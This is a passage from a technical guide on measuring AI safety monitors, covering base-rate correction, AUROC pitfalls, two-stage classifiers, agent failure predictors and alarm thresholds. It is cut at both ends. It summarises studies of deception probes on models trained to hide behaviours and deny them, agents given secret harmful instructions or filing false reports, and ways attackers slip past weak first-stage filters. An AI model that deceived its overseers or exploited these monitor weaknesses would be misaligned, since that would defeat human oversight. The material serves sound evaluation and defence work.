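If only the base rate has changed (label shift), the developer can correct the score exactly. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard formula for any number of classes. With two classes, it comes down to multiplying the odds:

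new odds = old odds × [new *b* / (1 − new *b*)] / [old *b* / (1 − old *b*)].

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. The old base rate was 50%, with odds of 1, and the new one is 0.1%, with odds of 1 to 999. The new odds are 19 to 999, which is a probability of about 1.9%. Other scores change as follows:

| Score learned at a 50% base rate | Corrected for 1% | Corrected for 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
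| 0.95 | 16.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 90.9% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, all the scores that matter fall in the top thousandth of the original scale, so the correction is only as good as the monitor's probabilities in that range. Many classifiers give extreme scores too often, and a developer would need a lot of test data to tell whether a score of 0.9999 deserves more confidence than one of 0.999.

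Rescaling gives the developer a score that can serve as a probability, for example to weigh the cost of a review against the chance of preventing harm. It doesn't make the monitor any better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. The conversations stay in the same order, so the ROC curve and the AUROC don't change. At the operating point with 90% recall and 1% false positives, precision is still 8.3%.

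### When the new base rate is unknown

The developer may know that the traffic differs from the test set without knowing the traffic's base rate. Under label shift, the developer can estimate that rate from the traffic without labelling any of it.

The simplest method estimates the base rate from the share of traffic that the monitor flags. It uses the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the monitor in place of the labeller. If a monitor with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 1.089% of conversations, the estimated base rate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%.

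Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes, such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and harmless requests. They look for the factor *w* by which each class has become more or less common. For the example monitor, 45% of the balanced test set is harmful and flagged, and 0.5% is harmless and flagged. Another 5% is harmful but unflagged, and 49.5% is harmless and unflagged. The flagged and unflagged shares of the traffic therefore give two equations:

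0.45 × *w*(harmful) + 0.005 × *w*(harmless) = 0.01089

0.05 × *w*(harmful) + 0.495 × *w*(harmless) = 0.98911

Harmful conversations make up 50% of the test set but 0.1% of deployment traffic, so their weight is *w*(harmful) = 0.1% / 50% = 0.002. The weight for harmless conversations is *w*(harmless) = 99.9% / 50% = 1.998.

The method works only if each class looks the same in the traffic as in the labelled data, every class in the traffic appears in the labelled data, and the equations have a single solution. With two classes, the last condition only requires the recall to differ from the false positive rate. The monitor can be biased or badly calibrated, because the method uses its verdicts and their known error rates. When sampling error makes the weight for a very rare class negative, Lipton and colleagues set it to zero before retraining a model with the weights. A zero weight can be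 used in training, but zero is no more believable than the negative value as an estimate of how much abuse a service has.

Saerens and colleagues estimate the base rate of the traffic from the classifier's scores. They start by assuming that it equals the training base rate. They then rescale every score to the assumed base rate, take the average of the rescaled scores as the next assumption, and repeat these two steps until the estimate converges.

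Suppose a monitor trained on balanced data gives two of ten conversations a score of 0.9 and the other eight a score of 0.1. The average score, 26%, is the first estimate of the base rate. Rescaled to that base rate, the scores become 0.76 and 0.04, and their average is 18.2%. Rescaling to 18.2% gives an average of 15.3%, and with further repetition the estimate settles at 12.5%. Real use requires far more than ten conversations.

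Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure by training small neural networks on balanced artificial data and applying them to test sets with other class proportions. When the true share of the first class was 10%, the repeated rescaling estimated 14.7% on average and the older method based on flagged shares estimated 18.1%. Both estimates were biased towards the 50% share in the training data. Part of the older method's error probably arose because the team measured the classifier's error rates on the training set, where a classifier makes fewer mistakes than on new data. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error rates on labelled cases kept out of training.

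The estimate of 14.7% was 4.7 percentage points too high, but using it still raised classification accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true proportions. For a safety monitor with a base rate of 0.1%, the same error would be 47 times the base rate. The study didn't test base rates below 10%, so its results are no reason to trust the procedure with rare harms.

Correcting for a change that hasn't happened can also do slight damage, and both teams advise testing for a change first. Under label shift, the developer can check by comparing the distribution of the monitor's scores on labelled test data with their distribution on recent traffic. If the base rate is the same, the distributions should match.

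### When the conversations themselves change

All these methods assume that harmful and harmless conversations each look the same in deployment as they did in the labelled data, and they fail if that isn't true. Lipton and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of pneumonia, which looks the same on an X-ray during an epidemic even though more people have it. The assumption is less likely to hold for jailbreaks, because they often change as they become more common.

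Here is what the example monitor's developer would conclude from the share of flagged traffic in five cases, while still assuming 90% recall and 1% false positives:

| What is true of the traffic | True base rate | Share flagged | Estimated base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both rates as in the test | 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| False positive rate is 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.19% | 0.21% |
| False positive rate is 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.99% | −0.01% |
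| False positive rate is 3% | 0.1% | 3.09% | 2.3% |
| Recall is 45% | 0.2% | 1.09% | 0.10% |

As with the imperfect labeller, a tiny error in the false positive rate can double the estimate or make it negative. In the fourth case, the false positive rate has tripled, perhaps after the launch of a coding product. A developer still using the old rate would conclude that abuse had risen 23-fold and that 68% of the alarms were true, when only 2.9% were.

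The last case is more dangerous because nothing seems to have changed. A new jailbreak has doubled the number of harmful conversations and halved the monitor's recall, so the monitor still raises 900 true alarms per million conversations, but it now misses 1,100 harmful conversations per million instead of 100.

Lipton and colleagues propose a way to check the assumption that only the base rate has changed. The developer reweights the labelled data to the estimated base rate and compares its features with those of the unlabelled traffic. If the assumption holds, the two should look alike apart from sampling error. This check could reveal a new kind of harmless traffic, but if only one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a complete change in the attacks would barely affect the comparison. They also call their correction one of the first things to try even when the assumption doesn't hold.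 That may be sensible advice for sorting images into ten classes of similar size, but when attacks are rare and attackers adapt, the developer should label some recent traffic before trusting any corrected figure.

### Ordinary and difficult negatives

Harmless test cases need as much attention as harmful ones, because at a low base rate they determine nearly all of the precision figure. Developers often collect hard negatives, such as a novelist's question about poisons, to test whether a detector relies on alarming words. Ho and colleagues recommend pairing every attack in a benchmark with legitimate calls that share its urgency, claims of authority or requests for money.

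They also warn that a defence may let through fewer of these deliberately difficult calls than of typical ones. Testers should therefore calculate precision using a pass-through rate measured on ordinary traffic or adjusted to match it.

A monitor's precision can depend heavily on how much of the harmless traffic consists of hard negatives. Suppose a monitor with 90% recall wrongly flags 10% of hard negatives and 0.5% of ordinary ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.9% if all harmless traffic were like the hard negatives and 15.3% if none of it were. If 2% of the harmless traffic is like the hard negatives, the overall false positive rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.69%, and precision is 11.5%. To do this calculation, the developer has to use a random sample to estimate how common hard negatives are.

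If the negatives (harmless cases) in a test set are too easy, such as only recipes and homework questions, the measured false positive rate will be too low and the projected precision too high. Easy negatives can also raise the AUROC without any improvement in the monitor. Developers can report results on hard and ordinary negatives separately, using the hard ones to find weaknesses and the ordinary ones to predict how many false alarms reviewers will get.

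### Natural or balanced training data

Matching the test set to the traffic doesn't mean that the training set has to match it too. Chu and colleagues compared the two options for their Taiwanese filter. They trained one version on data with 7.18% unsafe prompts, which they regard as the natural rate, and another on a set that was half unsafe. They tested both on the same 665 prompts, of which 20% were unsafe:

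| Training data | Training prompts | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.18% unsafe | 16,267 | 0.940 | 0.002 | 0.992 | 0.965 |
| 50% unsafe | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.962 | 0.962 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that keeping the natural proportions helps the filter avoid false positives, and they report a reduction of about fivefold. But the test set had only 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, so the filter raised one false alarm, compared with five for the balanced version, and caught 125 unsafe prompts, compared with 128. With one false alarm in 532 safe prompts, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1%, a range that includes the balanced version's 0.9%.

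The two training sets differ in size as well as proportions. Both contain about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the first has roughly 15,100 safe ones and the second only 1,170. The first filter was therefore trained on about thirteen times as many safe prompts, which may be the whole reason it raised fewer false alarms. To separate the effects of size and proportion, the team would have had to train on two sets of the same size, or give the safe prompts in the larger set less weight so that both classes counted equally.

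Even if the difference is real, both false positive rates may change in deployment. The team drew its safe examples from prompts that automatic tools had scored as low in toxicity, so the test set probably contained few borderline cases that are hard to classify. The precision of 0.992 applies to a base rate of 20%. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 532, precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be about 0.33.

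The proportion of harmful examples in the training data affects how readily a detector flags things, as the malware detectors trained on 90% malware showed. A developer can largely undo this effect by rescaling the scores or moving the threshold. Neither adjustment recovers the information in discarded examples, so it is usually better to train on all the harmless data available. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers from each class when the future proportions are unknown, but their advice is about which examples to pay people to label, so it doesn't justify discarding harmless examples the developer already has.

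### Monitors with two stages

Many monitors screen all traffic with a low-compute first stage, then examine whatever it flags with a more accurate second stage. The base rate is therefore much higher in the second stage's inputs than in the traffic as a whole.

Suppose the first stage has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. In a million conversations with a base rate of 0.1%, it passes on 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 1.9% of the 50,900 conversations that reach the second stage are therefore harmful, and a test set for the second stage alone should have the same base rate.

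If the example monitor were the second stage and still flagged 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, it would flag 855 of the 950 harmful conversations that reach it and about 500 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be 63%, compared with 8.3% when used alone. Overall recall would be 85.5%, because the first stage misses 50 harmful conversations and the second misses another 95.

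The assumed false positive rate for the second stage is almost certainly too low, because the harmless conversations it receives are the ones that resembled harmful ones enough for the first stage to flag them. If the second stage wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 1%, there are 4,995 false alarms alongside 855 true ones, and precision is 14.6%. In the worst case, the two stages make the same mistakes. The second stage then receives all 9,990 harmless conversations that it would have flagged by itself, and precision is 7.9%. The first stage would still save computing, but it would no longer reduce false alarms.

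In their study of cheaper filters for Claude, Cunningham and colleagues sometimes got slightly better results from two stages than from the strong classifier alone. They think this was because the stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many more prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged than prompts it would have rightly flagged. They caution that the gain on a fixed test set may disappear against an attacker, who only has to fool the weaker first stage to keep a prompt from reaching the stronger one.

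*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, in which a first stage scores every exchange between a user and Claude and sends about 10% of them to a second stage about three times its size. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the computation, despite being the smaller model, because it runs on every exchange. Sending on 10% of traffic can make the base rate in the second stage's input at most ten times higher, for instance 1% instead of 0.1%, and only if the first stage sends on every harmful exchange.

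The team set the second stage's threshold so that the stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when run by itself. If the first stage forwards 10% of such traffic, including everything the second stage would flag, the second stage will flag 1% of what it receives. An engineer who expected 0.1% would mistake this for a fault.

A later version of the system, which uses a linear probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system scores live traffic without acting on it. That rate is low enough for a large service to consider blocking flagged exchanges, and it means the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The flag rate includes both true and false alarms, so it doesn't determine precision. If 0.01% of the exchanges were harmful, at least 80% of the flags would be false.

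To measure how a two-stage monitor performs, the developer should run the whole system on ordinary traffic and on a separate collection of attacks, and count only the final alarms. Tests of the second stage alone should use conversations that the first stage has passed to it. If the developer changes the first stage's threshold, the second stage will receive a different mix of conversations, with a new base rate and harder or easier negatives, and its old test results will no longer apply.

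## What AUROC shows and what inflates it

A balanced test set doesn't by itself inflate the AUROC, which is the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation in which the harmful one scores higher. Adding more harmless conversations of the same kind adds pairs but doesn't change that share, apart from sampling error. Under label shift, a monitor therefore has the same AUROC at a base rate of 0.1% as at 50%.

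The AUROC can therefore stay high even when precision falls as far as the example monitor's does, from 98.9% to 8.3%. AUROCs measured on balanced test sets are often inflated because developers usually build these sets from collections whose harmless cases are easy to recognise, not because the sets are balanced.

### Two monitors with the same AUROC

Suppose monitors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.98. Monitor A scores 98% of harmful conversations above every harmless one, and the other 2% below every harmless one. Monitor B scores 2% of harmless conversations above every harmful one, and the other 98% below every harmful one. In both cases, the harmful conversation scores higher in 98% of harmful-harmless pairs.

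At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations, monitor A catches 98% of the harmful ones and monitor B catches none. If 0.1% of a million conversations were harmful, reviewers who started with monitor B's highest scores would read 19,980 harmless conversations before reaching a harmful one.

The confusion matrix gives a limit on how bad this can get. At a threshold with recall *t* and false positive rate *f*, every missed harmful conversation scores below every false alarm. At least (1 − *t*) × *f* of the pairs are therefore in the wrong order, and this can't exceed 1 − AUROC. Rearranging gives

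*t* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / *f*.

At a false positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.998 guarantees a recall of at least 80% and an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees at least 50%, but an AUROC of 0.99 or less doesn't guarantee any recall. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the AUROC has to be above 0.999 to guarantee any recall. Most monitors do better than these minimums, but the AUROC alone doesn't show by how much.

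### Easy and hard negatives

Each pair contains one harmless conversation, so the pairs can be grouped by the kind of harmless conversation they contain. The overall AUROC is the average of each kind's AUROC, weighted by how common that kind is in the test set.

Suppose 90% of the harmless test cases are easy, such as recipes, and the monitor's AUROC against them is 0.999. The other 10% are hard, such as a novelist's questions about poisons, and the AUROC against those is 0.75. The overall figure is

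0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.974.

The monitor misranks a quarter of the hard pairs, and these errors account for 97% of all the pairs it misranks. If the developer added recipes until 99% of the harmless cases were easy, the AUROC would rise to 0.997 with no change to the monitor. AUROC also averages over the harmful cases, so adding many copies of an obvious jailbreak raises it too.

Clues to a prompt's source can make comparisons easier too. They are probably one reason the AUROC of Fomin's attack detector fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of its training data.

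Testing only on hard negatives causes the opposite error and badly understates how well this monitor ranks ordinary conversations. Its AUROC on such a test would be 0.75. If 2% of the harmless traffic is hard, its AUROC on real traffic is 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.75, or 0.994.

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.994 can still have low precision. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that catches 90% of harmful conversations also flags 63% of the hard negatives and 0.1% of the easy ones. The overall false positive rate is 1.4%, and 93% of the false alarms come from the hard negatives. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision is about 6%.

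Developers should report AUROC separately for each kind of negative, because a single figure is useful only if the test set has the same mix of negatives as the cases the monitor will score. In a two-stage monitor, nearly all the negatives that reach the second stage may be hard ones.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Differences between tasks can make comparisons easy in tests of agent monitors. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that watch an agent and predict whether it will fail, so that developers can stop a failing run early and save computation. Published predictors often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, calculated over runs of many tasks.

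Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which one agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs themselves could give every run of the easier task a score of 0.1 and every run of the harder task a score of 0.9. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90 because the scores separate the harder task from the easier one. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score and so failed runs can't be distinguished from successful ones.

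In general, if *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model, then

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUROC.

In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs are within a task. The share is far smaller in a large benchmark, because each failed run is paired with successful runs of hundreds of other tasks. In one set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, only 0.07% of the pairs were within a task. The within-task AUROC could fall from 1 to 0 there and change the pooled figure by less than 0.001. (With several models, the remaining pairs can also differ in which model did the task.)

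The team used public records in which the same agent had attempted the same task repeatedly. The two largest sets were 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, from a project called SWE-agent, and 67,074 runs by a Qwen model, from SWE-rebench. The team's own predictors used features such as message lengths, errors and repetition in the first few turns, and no task appeared in both training and test data. The team also rebuilt one published predictor, Automata, and ran the released version of another, EarlyEval:

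| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Failure rate of the task, without seeing the run | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Features of the first 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Features of the first 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Automata, after one turn | SWE-agent | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, before the agent acts | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

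The 0.945 in the top row shows how high a score can get without any information about the run. It was calculated from the outcomes of other attempts at the same task, so it doesn't prove that published predictors reach their scores this way. A more practical predictor, using only the task description and the name of the code repository, had a pooled AUROC of about 0.60. The results for Automata and EarlyEval are more direct evidence of this, since both did much worse within tasks than between them.

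Linear probes on the agents' activations didn't help much. Their within-task AUROC averaged about 0.51 on each of two open models, although the activations contained detailed information about the repository and the length of the run. A small effect is still possible, since the test on one of the models ruled out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found a leak in the way some predictors are tested. Automata's original test includes a checkpoint a quarter of the way through each run, a position that depends on the run's total length and so can't be known until the run ends. Automata's AUROC was 0.630 at that checkpoint and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

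To find out how good a predictor must be for early stopping to help, the team replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks the agent solved. Stopping runs early increased that number only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early predictors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Information about task difficulty was much more useful. In another replay with 2 million tokens, an agent that chose tasks by expected difficulty and token use solved 162, compared with 53 for one that took them in turn.

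These thresholds apply to saving computation, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a monitor must be to stop sabotage, where a miss does far more harm. But the problem with pooling applies to any monitor of agent runs. If most of the harmful runs in a test involve administering servers and most of the harmless ones involve spreadsheets, a monitor can get a high AUROC by recognising server work. Such a monitor could help a developer decide which tasks to watch closely, but it would have no basis for stopping one server job and letting another continue.

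A developer can check for this by collecting harmful and harmless runs of the same tasks and reporting the within-task AUROC, along with the number of tasks that have both. The runs should come from the agent that the monitor will watch. Across the 17 models in the study, failures were harder to predict within a task when the model was stronger. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so a test on an older, weaker agent may overstate the monitor's performance. The models also differed in other ways, so their strength may not be the cause.

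### Recall at a low false positive rate and partial AUROC

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the most direct alternative to AUROC. It distinguishes monitors A and B clearly: at a 1% false positive rate, their recall is 98% and 0%, respectively. A developer can measure it on a balanced test set, but has to choose a false positive rate they can tolerate, and the 1% that many papers use is often too high.

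A developer who hasn't chosen a threshold can use a partial AUROC, which is the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false positive rates. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average recall over it. Between false positive rates of 0 and 1%, average recall is 0.98 for monitor A and 0 for monitor B.

The scale of the false positive axis affects a partial AUROC. Cunningham and colleagues used false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives half the weight to rates below 1%. A linear scale over the same range would give those rates only 9% of the weight. A partial AUROC reported without its range and scale is therefore hard to interpret, and two papers may use the same name for quite different quantities.

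### The debate over precision–recall area

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. For a monitor that scores at random, this area equals the base rate.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for precision-recall curves when negatives greatly outnumber positives. They say that readers misinterpret specificity, the share of negatives that a classifier leaves unflagged, but they don't claim that the ROC curve itself is wrong. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example monitor raises eleven false alarms for every true one, despite a seemingly near-perfect specificity of 99%.

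On a balanced test set, monitors A and B have precision–recall areas of 0.99 and 0.92, so both look good. At a base rate of 0.1%, the areas are 0.98 and 0.02. Each monitor still ranks the conversations in the same order, but the area now reflects how many false alarms monitor B puts at the top of its list. A balanced test set hides this problem, so the developer has to calculate the area with the test cases weighted to the deployment base rate.

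*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the common claim that the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is generally better than AUROC for comparing models when positives are rare. It also warns that AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common.

For example, suppose ten of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor ranks a harmless conversation first and a harmful one second. Swapping them raises the area under the precision–recall curve by 0.05. If the same mistake occurs at ranks 100 and 101, with five harmful conversations ranked above both, swapping the two raises the area by only 0.00006. Either swap raises the AUROC by 0.0001, because it corrects one of the 9,900 pairs of harmful and harmless conversations.

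The extra weight that precision–recall area gives to the top of the ranking helps a team that can read only the top few conversations. But if harmful conversations are much more common in English than in Hindi, a good monitor will put mostly English conversations near the top. A developer who chooses models by precision–recall area may then pick one that improves on English but not on Hindi. Separate results for each language would reveal this.

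The two papers are compatible. Saito and Rehmsmeier are mainly concerned with what a reader concludes from a plot, while McDermott and colleagues are concerned with which model a developer picks. For a monitor with a known review budget, neither area is as useful as the recall and precision at the threshold the developer would use. The metrics answer different questions:

| Question | Metric | Changes under label shift? |
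|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor generally score harmful cases above harmless ones? | AUROC | No |
| Can it tell a harmful run from a harmless run of the same task? | Within-task AUROC | No |
| How much harm does it catch at a false-alarm rate the developer can afford? | Recall at that false positive rate | No |
| Which monitor is better over a range of strict thresholds? | Partial AUROC over that range | No |
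| How free of false alarms is the top of the ranked list? | Precision–recall area at the deployment base rate | Yes |
| What share of alarms will be true? | Precision at a stated base rate and threshold | Yes |

### Deception probes

Research on deception probes, which check a language model's activations for signs that it is lying, shows how much the choice of metric matters for safety. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on activations from a model instructed to be honest or to deceive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%.

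Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the AI Security Institute and found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that only 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. Correcting this lowered the probe's recall on deceptive responses in a role-play test from 96% to 73.2% but didn't change the AUROC.

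Cooney and colleagues then tested several lie detectors on wider data. In the first test, they prompted models to lie about trivia questions. In the second, they trained models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The Apollo probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 in the first test to 0.75 in the second, and its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged) fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

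A second probe, which read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", had the same AUROC as the Apollo probe on the trained models (0.75), but its balanced accuracy was 0.65. Both probes' thresholds were meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. If the probes also flagged 1% of the honest answers in this test, recall would be about 5% for the Apollo probe and 31% for the second probe.

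A probe's AUROC also depends on the kind of lie it is tested on. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 for models of every size it tested, using its own data splits. By the formula above, this guarantees a recall of at least 80% at a false positive rate of 1%, but only on data like the test set. The paper also cites confidence intervals of ±0.002 as evidence that the result is stable, but these come from resampling the same data, so they can't show how the probes would handle other kinds of lie.

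*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested one linear probe on four kinds of lie. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 when a model tried to convince a user of something false about itself and 0.56 when the model hid what it knew about the user's gender. It was 0.31 when the model gave wrong answers to questions in a harmful context, and 0.13 when the model denied having dangerous knowledge. An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually scored honest answers higher than lies. Probes trained on part of each test set had AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00, so the activations did contain information that distinguishes lies from honest answers.

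The study also gives recall at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which can be misleading without a false positive rate. On the wrong answers in a harmful context, the probe caught 76% of lies despite its AUROC of 0.31. A flagged lie always scores higher than an unflagged honest answer, so the AUROC must be at least recall × (1 − false positive rate). With recall at 76%, the probe must have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

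One response is to train a separate probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that matching the probe's training prompts to the type of deception raised AUROC by an average of 0.108 across ten datasets. On one dataset, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, but the probe still ranked about 30% of pairs of deceptive and honest examples in the wrong order. To get this gain in deployment, a developer would need to know what type of deception to expect.

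In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tried the opposite approach and trained general probes on about 163,000 conversations from 28 groups of data. They tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to do something harmful alongside an ordinary task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

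The probes and text monitors look almost equal on these figures. But at a 1% false positive rate, on the agent where the gap was largest, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did. The team set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, so the rates in deployment could differ. The 1% is also a rate per step, so a long harmless run has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

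Two further tests show recall and AUROC coming apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, looked for false reports by agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox:

| Source | What the probe had to detect | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
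| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Denials to business customers | 0.997 | 94% at 2% false positives |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | The same denials to free users | 0.75 | 2% at 2% false positives |
| Zhang and colleagues | False claims about the agent's work | 0.979 | 18.9% at 1%, 56.8% at 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | False claims, omissions or evasive wording | 0.943 | 17.9% at 1%, 35.9% at 2% |

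With free users, the probe caught no more than random flagging would have, despite an AUROC of 0.75. The model had no hidden goal in those conversations, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may have believed its own denials. If so, not flagging them was correct, and the AUROC doesn't measure lie detection.

Zhang and colleagues measured recall per run but false positives per turn, so their false positive rate is not the share of honest runs flagged. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would mean flagging about 15% of honest runs. But if the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs, the formula limits that share to (1 − 0.979) / (1 − 0.189), or 2.6%, at the measured recall of 18.9%. The false alarms would then have to be concentrated in a few runs.

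The probe also read the activations of a different model from the agent that wrote the reports. The team replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model. A probe on the agent itself might do better or worse. Only 37 of the runs contained false claims, so a recall of 18.9% means seven detections, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%.

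## Setting an alarm threshold and counting the examples it needs

A monitor's recall at a 1% false positive rate is useful only if the developer can find a threshold that gives about 1% on new traffic. The developer has to find it without looking at the test set:

1. Set a false-alarm budget in the unit that each alarm applies to, for example 1% of harmless conversations.
2. Collect harmless cases for calibration that resemble the traffic and play no part in training or testing.
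3. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on those cases safely within the budget.
4. Freeze the monitor, the threshold and the rule for combining scores.
5. Run the test set once, and report the realised false positive rate and recall with their intervals and the number of cases behind each.

Suppose the developer has a false-alarm budget of 1% and 1,000 harmless conversations for calibration. The developer should choose a threshold that flags at most four of them, rather than the ten that 1% would allow, for reasons given below. On a test set of 5,000 other harmless conversations, the monitor then flags 25, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% (95% interval 0.3% to 0.7%). If it had flagged 100 and the developer had raised the threshold in response, those 5,000 conversations would have become calibration data, and the developer would need a new test set.

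### One threshold for all benchmarks

Many published results use a different threshold for each benchmark, which makes a detector look better than it would be in use. Suppose that on benchmark A, harmless prompts score below 0.3 and attacks above 0.4, while on benchmark B, harmless prompts score up to 0.6 and attacks above 0.7. Thresholds of 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B give perfect results on both. In deployment, prompts like those in A and B arrive together, and any single threshold either misses some of A's attacks or flags some of B's harmless prompts.

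Goehausen and Sousa used one threshold for 16 public benchmarks totalling 12,111 prompts. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flagged at most 1% of all the harmless prompts. At that threshold, their company's detector, Gate, caught 95.4% of attacks. When they maximised F1 without the 1% limit, Gate caught 98.9% of attacks but flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts.

Goehausen and Sousa also retuned the threshold on individual benchmarks to match the false positive rates reported for other detectors on those benchmarks. This raised Gate's F1 from 80.2% to 91.9% on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, and from 74.6% to 83.6% on ILION-Bench. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping", since the same prompts determine both the threshold and the score. Their main comparison table omits the retuned figure wherever it would be lower than the original.

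Their single threshold has a milder form of the same problem. They searched for it using predictions on the same 12,111 prompts they report results for, so the realised false positive rate of 1.0% partly results from the search. With one threshold and so many prompts, the effect on recall is probably small, but the result doesn't show what the false positive rate would be on new prompts. *Confidently Wrong* adopts the idea of a single frozen threshold from this evaluation.

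Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors and set each threshold for 1% false positives on the benchmark's own harmless cases. Liu notes that this favours the detectors, because anyone deploying one has to choose the threshold in advance. Even so, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and banking. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. One of the flagged outputs was a message confirming a password change.

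A default threshold of 0.5 can also be too high. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in South-East Asian languages, found that F1 for two widely used classifiers peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) keeps 0.5 throughout because its development data contain no harmless examples. Tuning on such data would lower the threshold to catch more harm, with no way to count the extra false alarms. Keeping 0.5 was sensible for that comparison, but a developer who plans to use a classifier should collect the missing harmless examples.

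### The minimum number of harmless cases

The strictest threshold that can be set from *n* harmless calibration cases is their highest score, with the monitor flagging only cases that score above it. If the false-alarm budget is *a*, this threshold is too low when more than a share *a* of harmless traffic scores above it. That can happen only if none of the *n* cases came from the top-scoring share *a* of that traffic. Each case falls outside that share with probability 1 − *a*, so all *n* do with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*.

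If the developer accepts a probability of at most *d* that the true rate is over budget, then (1 − *a*)^*n* ≤ *d*. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − *a*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ log(*d*) / log(1 − *a*).

At 95% confidence, *d* is 0.05:

| False-alarm budget | Minimum independent harmless cases |
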